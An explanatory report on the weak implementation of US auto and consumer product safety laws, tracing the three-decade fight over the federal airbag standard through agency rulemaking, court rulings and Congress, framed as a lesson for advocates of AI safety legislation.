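# Weak implementation of US auto and consumer product safety laws, and the lesson for AI safety advocates

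## The two safety laws and how a law becomes an enforceable rule

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gave the United States government its first general powers over the safety of cars and ordinary household goods. The 1966 Act led to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes safety standards for vehicles. The 1972 Act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Neither law had much effect when signed, because officials still had to find money and staff, write rules, inspect factories and penalise violators. Implementation means all the work between the signing of a law and its effect on products. In both cases, much of what Congress had promised arrived late, in weaker form or not at all. Campaigners for laws on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to win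 statutes, so they have a practical reason to study the stages at which these earlier laws fell short.

### Who won the laws, and what Congress promised

In the early 1960s, federal safety rules covered railways, aircraft and ships, but the federal government left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law. Car makers blamed accidents on drivers and roads. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), road accidents killed 49,000 people in 1965, when Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. Ralph Nader, a lawyer then writing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, was an unpaid consultant to Ribicoff's subcommittee. Nader argued that drivers would always make mistakes, and that building cars to protect people in a crash was a more lasting remedy than urging drivers to be careful.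 The Johnson administration's bill would have required no new safety features before the 1970 models. Ribicoff asked whether the country meant to let 50 million unregulated new cars be built in the meantime.

General Motors had paid private detectives to look for material that would discredit Nader, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised before the subcommittee on national television. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), the scandal turned Nader's slow-selling book into a bestseller and gave the bill its momentum. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, the House approved the final text by 365 to 0, and Congress made the law stronger than the president's proposal. Lyndon Johnson signed it on 9 September and promised buyers that every new car would be "as safe as modern knowledge knows how to build it". Nader was more guarded that day, writing that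 the potential now existed for finding remedies and that the new agency would need the support of government, industry and the public.

In 1970 the National Commission on Product Safety, a temporary body that Congress had set up in 1967, recommended a permanent agency. Congress created one two years later through the *Consumer Product Safety Act*, in which it found that an "unacceptable number" of products carried unreasonable risks of injury. The Act directed the agency to protect the public against those risks, help consumers compare products for safety, develop uniform standards and promote research into the causes of injuries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) puts the agency's remit at roughly 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, with exclusions that include cars, food, drugs and firearms.

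### What a vehicle standard had to satisfy

A safety standard is a binding rule on how a product must perform before anyone may sell it. Standards for vehicles are called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Section 103 of the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required each one to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms.

Congress defined motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury when accidents happen, so the agency could regulate padding and steering columns as well as brakes. The Act also required standards to be objective, which meant that any manufacturer could repeat the measurement. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck out part of the airbag standard because the crash-test dummy it specified did not meet this requirement.

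Congress left the practicability test open. It told the agency to consider whether a standard was "reasonable, practicable and appropriate" for the type of vehicle, but did not say how anyone should prove it. It also did not list cost among the tests. The Senate's report on the bill called safety "the overriding consideration", and the judges in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) later quoted those words.

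But Congress also wanted the agency to force new technology. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst define technology forcing as requiring innovations that manufacturers would not pursue on their own. They call it one of the main aims of the Act, along with protecting every motorist equally regardless of means and ranking safety above cost. There is little evidence from ordinary use for a device that no manufacturer wants to build, so the more ambitious a standard is, the harder it is to show beforehand that it is practicable.

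Congress avoided this problem for the first standards. It ordered initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the law was signed, and new and revised ones a year later. Both dates were statutory deadlines, meaning dates set in the law itself by which an agency must issue a rule. The government published the initial standards on 3 February 1967, three days late (*Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, 6th Cir. 1972). This is some evidence that a new agency can issue rules quickly, but only when somebody else has already worked out their technical content.

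Recalls were a minor part of the 1966 auto safety law. A recall is the repair, replacement or refund of products already sold, because of a defect or a breach of a standard. The 1966 law required a manufacturer that found a safety defect to notify purchasers by certified mail and describe the defect, the risk and the repair needed. The manufacturer did not have to pay for the repair, although it did have to buy back or fix defective cars that dealers had not yet sold. Mashaw and Harfst write that Congress added the recall power "almost as an afterthought". Reformers associated case-by-case enforcement with the lethargy of older agencies, and they understood that equipment failure caused only a tiny share of accidents. NHTSA nevertheless came to rely on recalls more than on standards.

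Each non-conforming vehicle counted as a separate violation with a fine of up to $1,000, but the total for a related series of violations could not exceed $400,000, a limit a company could reach with 400 cars. Prosecutors could also ask a court to stop the sales, which was the more serious threat to a large manufacturer.

### A department's agency and an independent commission

Congress first gave the power over vehicle standards to the Secretary of Commerce. That power passed to the Department of Transportation when it opened in April 1967. At the end of 1970, another law gave NHTSA its present name and made it a separate administration within the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), the president appoints the administrator with the Senate's consent, and the administrator exercises powers that legally belong to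 the Secretary of Transportation.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The 1972 law let the president remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Congressional Research Service said in 2018 that this arguably gave the commission more independence than an agency whose heads serve at the president's pleasure.

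A new president could therefore change vehicle safety policy by choosing a new secretary and administrator, while a majority on the commission could outlast an election. For decades, presidents also exempted independent commissions from the White House review they required for departments' rules. But a commission can act lawfully only with a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. This commission's quorum is normally three, though it can be lower when seats are vacant, and a commission reduced to two members can continue to act for only six months. A president who nominates nobody, or a Senate that confirms nobody, can therefore halt the commission's work without changing the law.

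The protection against removal may not survive. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the equivalent protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar provisions at other commissions are now on "precarious legal footing".

### From statute to effect

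An agency needs money before it can make rules. In the 1966 Act Congress authorised up to $11 million for the vehicle programme in its first fiscal year, rising to $23 million in the third, excluding tyre safety. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Boyd (1966), in *Statement by Alan S. Boyd*, made the department's request to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, almost four weeks after the signing ceremony and less than four months before the first deadline. Agency capacity is the money, staff, expertise, information and legal power an agency has to carry out its law. It affects the pace of everything that follows, and it can shrink while the law stays the same. NHTSA reportedly had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

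Rulemaking is the procedure by which an agency proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. Staff must first establish what is injuring people and devise a test that measures protection against it. How much work this takes depends on what the statute requires. NHTSA told Congress in 2024 that complex technical research can delay a rule because the data needed to satisfy the law do not yet exist. The agency may then publish an advance notice, which asks for information before the agency proposes a rule. This is useful when manufacturers know more than the regulator does, but it makes the process longer.

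The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, opens a public docket and sets a period for comments. Anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the submissions it receives, which can number in the hundreds of thousands for a contested rule. Comments can improve the rule by exposing errors or practical obstacles. They also build the record on which a manufacturer may later sue, so the agency has a reason to answer even small objections at length. Mashaw and Harfst report a safety campaigner's testimony that an industry executive once told him companies resist even minor proposals because regulators busy with little things "never get to the big ones". If the agency changes its proposal in a way the public could not reasonably have anticipated, it must publish a second notice and take comments again. This protects people from surprise, but it also means that major revisions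 take more work.

The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, reviews major rules before an agency within a department publishes them. The 1966 Act did not require this review; presidents added it later. Review can catch a rule whose costs far exceed its benefits, but the White House can also use it to hold a draft for as long as it likes or to ask for a milder one. Mashaw and Harfst find both delay and weakening in NHTSA's later record.

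After the agency issues the final rule, companies and others may petition it to reconsider. A petition can be an easy way to correct a mistake. But it also requires the same overworked staff to review the rule again, and it gives objectors who lost the argument during the comment period another chance to win a longer timetable or an exemption.

Once the agency issued an order, section 105 of the 1966 Act let anyone it would adversely affect petition a federal court of appeals before the sixtieth day after it was issued. Lawyers call this pre-enforcement review, meaning a challenge to a rule before anyone has had to comply with it. Companies other than car makers could also sue. In one of the earliest cases, *Automotive Parts & Accessories Ass'n v. Boyd* (1968), an accessory manufacturer and two trade associations objected to a requirement that cars leave the factory with head restraints already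 fitted. The agency won. Rules that required new technology were harder to defend because, as Mashaw and Harfst point out, courts came to ask for real-world evidence that a requirement was feasible, but early review meant that nobody had yet tried to meet it.

A rule that survives must still give manufacturers lead time to redesign and retool. Congress set this at between 180 days and one year, unless the Secretary found good cause for a different date and published the reasons. An extension may be justified when a part needs new tooling, but it is also an inconspicuous way to weaken a standard, because the wording stays the same while manufacturers sell another year's cars that don't have to meet it.

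Finally, a standard for new products doesn't take full effect until the old products wear out. The 1966 standards applied only to vehicles built on or after the effective date. The Levin Center counts 91 million vehicles on American roads in 1965. If Ribicoff's 50 million new cars represented six years of production, factories were making a little over eight million a year, and replacing the whole fleet would have taken about eleven years even if every new car displaced an old one. To address this gap, Congress also ordered standards for used vehicles, due within two years of the signing. But when a protection is required only in new cars, a year's delay at the start leaves some people less safe until the last car built without it is off the road.

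The Consumer Product Safety Commission makes rules in broadly the same way, but faces more obstacles. The original law gave outside groups a large part in drafting the commission's standards, which proved slow. In 1981 Congress required the commission to defer in most cases to voluntary standards, which are product specifications written mainly by industry bodies and not binding unless a law or rule adopts them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1981 amendments also added steps beyond the usual notice and comment. These steps arguably gave interested parties a fairer hearing, and potentially made mandatory rules slower and more costly to write.

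### Losses in the text and losses afterwards

Some of the weakness was visible in the text at signing. Congress required manufacturers to notify owners of defects but not to repair them for free, capped fines at a level that 400 cars would reach, and banned any state standard that differed from a federal one on the same aspect of performance, so a weak federal standard could block a stronger state one. Nobody could have found White House review in the 1966 Act. Pre-enforcement review was partly visible, because Congress put it in the text but judges decided how much proof to demand. The 1981 amendments are harder to classify, because they are also statutory text, but opponents of regulation won them nine years after the advocates' victory.

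The cases divide roughly by whether a willing and properly funded agency could have delivered the promised protection under the law as Congress first wrote it. If not, the advocates' mistake, or unavoidable compromise, was in the drafting. In the other cases, the protection was lost in budget hearings, comment dockets, White House meetings and courtrooms, and saving it would have required people still working there years after the law was signed.

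## The passive-restraint standard, 1969 to 1998

In July 1969 the Department of Transportation asked for comments on a plan to require airbags in new cars by January 1972. The requirement did not cover every new car and light truck until September 1998. Officials, judges and members of Congress fought over it as part of Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting vehicle occupants in a crash. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices up to 1981 and called the history "complex and convoluted".

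A passive restraint protects a car's occupants without any action on their part. An airbag inflates when a sensor detects the sudden slowing in a crash. An automatic seat belt stays attached to the door and settles around the occupant as the door shuts. An ignition interlock works with ordinary belts and stops the engine from starting until the people in the front seats have fastened them. The table lists the main decisions and how each affected the deadline for manufacturers to provide passive protection.

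| Date | Who acted, and by what power | Decision | Compliance date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Department of Transportation, advance notice | Seeks comments on compulsory airbags | 1 January 1972 (suggested) |
| May 1970 | The department, proposed rule | Proposes passive protection | 1 January 1973 (proposed) |
| November 1970 | The department, final rule | Requires passive protection | 1 July 1973 for front seats, 1 July 1974 for all |
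| March 1971 | NHTSA, after petitions for reconsideration | Reissues the rule | 15 August 1973 for front seats |
| February 1972 | NHTSA, amendment | Allows interlocks for two years instead | 15 August 1975 |
| December 1972 | Sixth Circuit, pre-enforcement review | Strikes out the test dummy | None until NHTSA specifies a better dummy |
| Late 1974 | Congress, new statute | Bans interlocks, creates a congressional veto | No change |
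| 1975 | NHTSA, amendment | Extends the date by a year | 31 August 1976, on paper |
| December 1976 | Secretary Coleman, amendment | Suspends the requirement, plans a demonstration | None |
| June 1977 | Secretary Adams, new final rule | Restores the requirement in stages | September 1981 for large cars, September 1983 for all |
| April 1981 | NHTSA under Secretary Lewis, amendment | Delays the first stage | September 1982 for large cars |
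| October 1981 | NHTSA, final rule | Rescinds the requirement | None |
| August 1982 | D.C. Circuit, after overturning the rescission | Puts off compliance | 1 September 1983 |
| June 1983 | Supreme Court, judicial review | Rejects the rescission, allows a suspension | None |
| July 1984 | Secretary Dole, final rule | Restores the requirement unless enough states pass belt laws | 10% of cars from September 1986, all from September 1989 |
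| 1991 | Congress, new statute | Makes airbags compulsory | In stages to September 1998 |

### From seat belts to a deadline for airbags

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement for seat belts, and nobody objected to it. But few people wore the belts. According to the evidence before the Sixth Circuit in 1972, use was 20 to 30 per cent for lap belts and 1 to 5 per cent for lap and shoulder belts together. Forecasts of belt use with interlocks or compulsory-use laws went no higher than 60 per cent. The belts worked very well when worn. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 accident cases found that nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt had died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

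The government could therefore try to get people to use the equipment they already had, as the manufacturers wanted, or require equipment that worked without their cooperation. The department chose the second option, which suited its powers because the 1966 Act let it regulate vehicles, while the states set the rules for drivers.

The notice of 2 July 1969 described airbags as being in the final stages of development. Over the next two and a half years the compliance date slipped four times. The proposed rule of May 1970 gave manufacturers another year. More than 120 people and organisations commented, and the final rule that November moved the date to July 1973 for front seats. Manufacturers petitioned for reconsideration, and in March 1971 NHTSA moved the date to mid-August so that the rule would start with the new model year. In February 1972 it let manufacturers use belts with an ignition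 interlock for two more years, which delayed full passive protection until August 1975. The 1966 Act allowed these delays because it let the Secretary amend a standard and, for good cause, give more than a year's notice.

So the department had conceded more than three and a half years of delay before any court ruled. Manufacturers complained to the Sixth Circuit that the rule kept changing, but the court observed that they had asked for almost all the changes, most of which relaxed the rule or gave them more time. Some of the pressure came outside the public docket. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history supported by the pro-airbag Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, records a presidential intervention in the early 1970s, alongside another delay.

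The rule was a performance standard. It limited the forces that instruments in a test dummy could record when a car hit a barrier, and manufacturers could meet those limits however they liked. At first only airbags could do it. In 1971 NHTSA added terms for automatic belts because it thought they would protect people equally well. Owners could not detach the belts it had in mind that year.

### The test dummy

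Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers petitioned the Sixth Circuit before any deadline for mandatory passive protection arrived. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, they argued that NHTSA could only require devices that were ready to install. The court held instead that Congress had meant the agency to push manufacturers into developing new technology, provided it did not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. The judges also rejected the argument that airbags were too immature for the rule to be practicable. General Motors had announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars and light trucks would have passive protection as standard, and Ford had just delivered the first of 200 airbag cars to the insurer Allstate.

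The manufacturers also argued that belts protected people better than airbags. The court thought neither device was clearly superior. Belts worked better when a car rolled over or hit several things in succession, while airbags spread the force over more of the body and didn't require anyone to remember to use them. Given how few people wore belts, the judges left the choice to NHTSA.

The companies won their challenge to the test dummy. The court interpreted the Act's requirement for objective standards to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must produce identical results. NHTSA had taken its dummy specification from a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which had written it in general terms to describe a research tool. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the force that instruments recorded in the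 head. It also allowed large differences in how the chest gave way and how the head was built. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model of car with dummies that met the specification, and one could pass the car while the other failed it.

NHTSA had called the dummy the best available, without claiming that it was fully objective, and had promised a better one. It also offered not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if the manufacturer's own tests had shown compliance and the difference came from the dummies. The court called this offer "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the dummies were to blame. It held that NHTSA could require manufacturers to invent a safety device but not leave them to invent the instrument for measuring it.

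Judge William Miller dissented. He read "objective" to mean measurable, and pointed out that the Act distinguished safety standards from the methods of checking compliance with them. On his reading, the limits on injury could stand while NHTSA and the industry improved the dummy together. He warned that the majority had postponed a promising device indefinitely. The manufacturers had a real grievance, since a company could face heavy fines over a test it could not reproduce. But Miller was right about the delay. The court upheld the decision to require passive restraints but ordered NHTSA to delay them until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a new dummy. NHTSA later told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus.

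### The interlock and the revolt against it

For cars built after August 1973, NHTSA had offered manufacturers three options: full passive protection, passive protection in the front seats only, or belts with an interlock. Judge John Peck (1973) explained in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that the ruling on the dummy had invalidated the first two and left only the interlock. That option had also used the dummy to test the front belts, so Ford asked the court to send the whole interlock amendment back to the agency. Peck refused. The belts could instead meet the older federal standard for belt strength and materials, and the interlock requirement would start on time.

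Ford did not object to the interlock itself. Peck noted that Ford and other manufacturers had asked for it as an alternative to passive restraints, which they considered premature, and as a way to get more people to wear belts. White later wrote, correctly, that most car makers chose the interlock, but the court had left them few other options.

The device prevented the engine from starting unless each person in the front sat down and then fastened the belt, in that order. Unfastening a belt on the road set off a light and a warning sound. A driver who stalled could restart within three minutes without repeating the sequence, and a switch under the bonnet overrode the system for one trip at a time.

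Belt use rose briefly. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright (1979) recalled that the interlock annoyed motorists so much that they disabled it, and that by late 1974 the public's irritation had driven Congress to act. The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 prohibited any standard that required an interlock or a continuous warning buzzer, or that allowed manufacturers to comply by using one. Congress also gave itself a veto over any new occupant-protection standard that manufacturers could satisfy with something other than seat belts. The department had to submit such a standard to Congress, and the two houses could reject it by resolution.

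Congress's ban on interlocks did not cover passive restraints, but it weakened them indirectly. In April 1974 a manufacturer had suggested that automatic belts should have an ordinary latch, so that people could get out after a crash. NHTSA agreed, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to refasten the belt. When Congress outlawed both devices, NHTSA still allowed the latch, so an owner could unlatch an automatic belt once and never use it again. This change attracted far less notice than the interlock ban, but in 1981 it was the main argument for abolishing the whole passive-restraint requirement.

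### Coleman's demonstration and Adams's mandate

NHTSA extended the nominal deadline to August 1976. That June, Secretary of Transportation William Coleman called a public hearing on the future of the standard, and the Department of Transportation (1976) announced that it would propose keeping the existing options for another year. In December, in the last weeks of the Ford administration, Coleman found that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible and would protect people much better. He suspended the requirement anyway because he expected the public to resist it as it had resisted the interlock.

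Instead, he proposed putting up to 500,000 cars with passive restraints on the road so that people could get used to them. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) gives the terms he negotiated in January 1977. General Motors would build 300,000 cars with airbags, Ford 140,000 and Mercedes-Benz 900. Volkswagen would build at least 125,000 with automatic belts, including those it had made since the 1975 model year. Buyers would pay about $100 for airbags across the front, and three insurers promised to cut premiums for medical coverage by 30 per cent. The agreement released the manufacturers from their obligations if the government made passive restraints compulsory.

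Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, reopened the question within about four months. He accepted most of Coleman's findings on effectiveness and cost but disagreed about how the public would react. He reasoned that the interlock had angered people because they had to do something before they could drive, whereas a passive restraint required no action. Neither man had much evidence. Coleman had called his forecast a matter of judgment, and Adams was relying on an analogy. Adams's argument seems the better one for airbags, but it was weaker for automatic belts, which people would see and have to wear.

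In June 1977 Adams issued a new rule under the same statutory power. It was to be phased in by wheelbase, starting with the largest cars in the 1982 model year and covering all cars by the 1984 model year. The department submitted the rule to Congress, where the Senate shelved a resolution to reject it and the full House took no action. The manufacturers used their exit clause and abandoned the demonstration, though Adams asked them to continue voluntarily. Volkswagen kept selling automatic belts and General Motors offered them on the Chevette, but General Motors had withdrawn its optional airbag in 1976. According to NHTSA, no manufacturer offered airbags to the public in the United States again until Mercedes-Benz did so on some 1984 models. Adams had given up about 440,000 promised airbag cars for a mandate that never took effect, although he could hardly have known that in 1977.

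Opponents sued from both sides. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, argued that the evidence for airbags was too thin. The department had run over 2,000 crash tests, some with human volunteers. About 12,000 cars with airbags were also on American roads, and more people had died in them in frontal crashes than the tests had predicted. Wright thought the number of cars was too small, and several of the accidents too unusual, to discredit the tests. He also accepted that new methods of inflation would reduce the danger to children sitting close to the dashboard. That danger turned out to be real when passenger airbags became common.

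Nader and the group Public Citizen objected that Adams had allowed four years for the first cars and six for the last, when the usual maximum was one. They said that economic hardship alone was not good cause for the longer schedule, and suspected that Adams had chosen it to avoid a veto in Congress. Wright found little evidence for the suspicion and held that the need to retool factories and prepare the public was good cause.

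Nader's group lost the case, but this delay may have done more harm than any other. Under the usual one-year limit, manufacturers would have had to start complying in 1978, well before the 1980 presidential election. Adams's schedule put the first compliance date eight months after the next president took office. An earlier date was also risky, because airbags were harder to fit in small cars and a rushed mandate might have given Congress a reason to use its veto.

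Wright also rejected Adams's position that the law did not require the secretary to consider public acceptance. He reasoned that a device motorists disabled could hardly be practicable or meet the need for safety, so the department had to take the public's likely reaction into account. He upheld the rule because Adams had done so. But the finding mattered later, because any secretary who wanted to require less could cite public resistance as a legally relevant reason.

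### The 1981 rescission

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and manufacturers prepared to comply. In February 1981, after Reagan took office, the new Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, which the administration had promised to relieve. In April his department delayed the requirement for large cars by a year and proposed several other changes, including abolishing the rule. In October NHTSA abolished the requirement.

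NHTSA argued that manufacturers no longer planned to use airbags, though its own analysis that month still described the technology as sound. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 the companies intended to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and it did not consider a cost of about $1 billion reasonable for such an uncertain gain. It also feared that an expensive rule with little effect would turn people against safety measures in general.

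The manufacturers had ordinary commercial reasons for choosing automatic belts over airbags. Higher fuel prices had shifted demand towards small cars, where airbags were harder to fit, and NHTSA estimated in 1984 that automatic belts cost $40 per car, against $320 for front airbags. The sequence was still awkward for the agency, because the companies had chosen the cheapest permitted way to comply and NHTSA then cited the weakness of that choice as grounds for dropping the requirement.

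Two parties with a financial stake, the large car insurer State Farm and an association of independent insurers, challenged the decision. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in 1982 and asked NHTSA whether manufacturers could comply by September 1983. Relying on what the manufacturers told it, the agency replied that September 1985 was the earliest practicable date. The companies had stopped preparing after the rule was rescinded, so even a quick victory in court could not have restored the old timetable.

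### What the Supreme Court decided

The manufacturers' association argued to the Supreme Court that judges should treat revoking a rule like refusing to make one, a decision courts rarely overturn. White, writing for the Court, rejected this argument because the statute provided for review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard and did not distinguish between them. The Court therefore applied the usual test, under which courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary and capricious. An agency may change its policy, but it has to examine the relevant evidence and explain why the facts support the change.

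The Court also held that the lower court had been wrong to demand unusually strong reasons from NHTSA. The lower court had done so because it read various votes in Congress since 1974 as a commitment to passive restraints. White thought those votes proved very little. Congress had declined to veto the 1977 rule, but the House had voted by a large majority against funding enforcement of any standard that denied buyers the choice of manual belts.

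All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted unlawfully on airbags. If people would detach automatic belts, the obvious response was to require airbags instead, which the agency still considered effective. NHTSA might have had good reasons not to do so, but it did not discuss this option in its statement. The industry's lawyers offered reasons in court, including the difficulty with small cars and the risk of public hostility. White refused to consider them because an agency has to defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The justices also all agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it rejected a belt that could not be detached but spooled out to let people escape.

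The justices split five to four on detachable belts. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbit drivers had found that 34 per cent of those with manual belts used them, compared with 84 per cent of those with automatic belts. NHTSA had discounted these figures because the automatic belts came with an interlock and the buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that this was a judgment for experts, but it faulted the agency for overlooking inertia. A driver has to remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once refastened, stays in use until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists already wore belts sometimes, so there was reason to expect many of them to leave an automatic belt connected. The majority did not find that they would, and sent the question back to the agency.

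Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought that NHTSA had adequately explained its decision. The agency had acknowledged that belt use might rise a little but judged the gain too small to justify the cost. Rehnquist added that the agency's change of view seemed to follow from the election of a president of another party, which he called "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reconsidering costs and benefits within the limits of the statute.

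Rehnquist had a fair point about how much proof an agency should need when it predicts behaviour, but NHTSA's reason for dismissing the surveys was weaker than he acknowledged. White reported in a footnote that General Motors had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and 70 per cent of drivers still used the automatic belts, compared with 31 per cent for manual belts. The interlock could not explain that difference, although the kind of people who bought the cars might.

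The insurers won, but the ruling did not put airbags in cars. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration and said the agency had sufficient grounds to suspend the requirement in the meantime. A new administration now had to give a reasoned explanation to abolish a standard or replace it with a different rule, but it could still suspend one.

### Dole's rule and its trap door

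Elizabeth Dole, who had succeeded Lewis, restarted the rulemaking. Her department asked the public 91 questions in October 1983, held hearings in three cities and received more than 7,800 comments. Her rule of July 1984 restored the substance of the 1977 requirement and still allowed detachable belts. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10 per cent of the cars they built after 1 September 1986, 25 per cent a year later, 40 per cent the year after that, and all cars from 1 September 1989.

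Dole also explained why she did not require airbags in every car, an explanation the Supreme Court had found missing. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, which defended her rule in later litigation, set out her reasons. She thought airbags cost too much, did little in rollovers and rear-end collisions, and posed problems in small cars. The public worried that they would go off by accident or release dangerous chemicals. A mandate might also discourage better inventions, and she was unsure that a law about performance let her prescribe one device. The brief quoted Wright's 1979 decision, which had upheld a stronger rule than Dole's, to show that public opinion was relevant.

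Dole rewarded manufacturers for fitting airbags but did not require them to do so. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars towards the quota. A company using airbags could therefore meet the first year's 10 per cent quota by equipping 6.67 per cent of its cars.

Her most unusual provision was that the department would cancel the passive-restraint requirement if, by 1 April 1989, states with two-thirds of the American population had passed seat belt use laws that met certain criteria. The challengers called this a "trap door", according to the court's opinion in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance v. Dole*.

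There was a serious case for Dole's rule. NHTSA estimated that a lap and shoulder belt, when worn, cut the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for an airbag alone. A belt law could also protect people in cars already on the road. But belts and airbags worked best together, with an estimated reduction of 45 to 55 per cent, and the rule would have dropped the federal requirement if enough states passed belt laws. That could have left up to a third of Americans with neither.

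For fifteen years manufacturers had told federal officials that people should simply wear their seat belts. Under the provision, they would now escape the federal rule entirely if they could persuade enough state legislatures to require belt use. The phase-in made this lobbying less valuable, since a company had to equip its first cars in 1986 and could not know until 1989 whether the requirement would survive.

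Supporters of airbags also wanted belt laws, but had reason to prefer ones that fell short of Dole's criteria. A state could easily pass a law that was popular and weak. LSU Law's teaching notes on the case cite Missouri, which set a $5 penalty and did not let police stop a car for a belt violation.

Insurers and the State of New York challenged the provision in court. In September 1986 the appeals court declined to rule on it, because too few states had passed qualifying laws and the cancellation might never happen. The court also rejected New York's separate claim that Dole should have required airbags or non-detachable belts, and the Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1987. The first quota was in force by then, seventeen years after the first notice.

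### From permitted to compulsory

States passed belt laws, but too few of these laws qualified by April 1989, so the requirement took full effect for cars that September. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles 2004) dates the first passive-restraint standard to 1984. The department had issued one in 1970, but Dole's 1984 standard was the first that manufacturers had to obey.

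Manufacturers could still comply with automatic belts alone, but these lost out in the market because customers believed that airbags were safer. Albaum writes that Ford and General Motors had helped develop airbags before turning against the regulations, and that they changed position again in the early 1990s, when driver airbags proved to have strong sales appeal. According to Abeles, Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler had adopted airbags early and gained a reputation for safety that helped sell their other cars.

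Costs also fell steeply once factories made airbags in large numbers. In 1984 the department had estimated that airbags across the front would cost $320 a car, while manufacturers had estimated $800. Abeles finds that the industry's forecasts tended to be too high, sometimes deliberately, because companies assumed small production runs and spread the investment in unusual ways. Forecasts by government and advocacy groups were often too low. Manufacturers passed most of the cost on to buyers, and total sales hardly fell.

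The market might not have done the same without a rule. Before Dole's phase-in, American buyers had almost no airbag cars to choose from, and General Motors had dropped its airbag option after a few years. The quotas and extra credit gave companies a reason to build some, and customers then showed a preference for them that neither the manufacturers nor Coleman had expected. Albaum, a former executive at an insurer that supported airbags, admits to not being neutral and concludes that regulation and markets are not simple opposites.

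Congress made airbags compulsory in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, so manufacturers could no longer rely on automatic belts. The statute also resolved Dole's doubt about whether the department could require a particular device. By then, the government had stopped forcing a reluctant industry to develop new technology. Mashaw and Harfst place the 1991 law at the start of a period in which NHTSA mostly required technologies that manufacturers were already installing.

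According to Kratzke (1995), in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*, all new cars and light trucks had to have airbags from 1998. The last stage took effect that September. Some companies had put airbags in all their models as soon as Congress acted, while others added them gradually, so by the end the mandate mainly forced the slower manufacturers to catch up.

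## What the delay cost, and the case for caution

Justice White's 1983 opinion cites a 1977 government estimate that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. By 2012, 95 per cent of cars and 91 per cent of light trucks on American roads had airbags. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015) gives NHTSA's official estimate of the lives airbags saved that year as 2,213. Any estimate of the harm caused by the delay depends heavily on which of these two estimates it starts from.

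### Why the forecasts were too high

The government had already become less optimistic by 1984. In its analysis for Dole's rule, NHTSA estimated that airbags in every car would save 3,780 to 8,630 lives a year if nobody wore a belt as well. Automatic belts, which people could detach, would save 520 to 980 lives a year if 20 per cent of people used them, and 5,030 to 7,510 if 70 per cent did. The agency had also lowered its estimate of how much an ordinary lap and shoulder belt cut the risk of death, from the figure of close to 60 per cent suggested by earlier research to between 40 and 50 per cent. It did so after investigators reviewed 781 deaths of unbelted people and concluded that belts would have made little difference in nearly half of them.

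Higher belt use is probably the largest reason for the remaining gap. The 1984 forecasts used a baseline in which about one person in eight wore a belt. By 2012 the figure was 86 per cent, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

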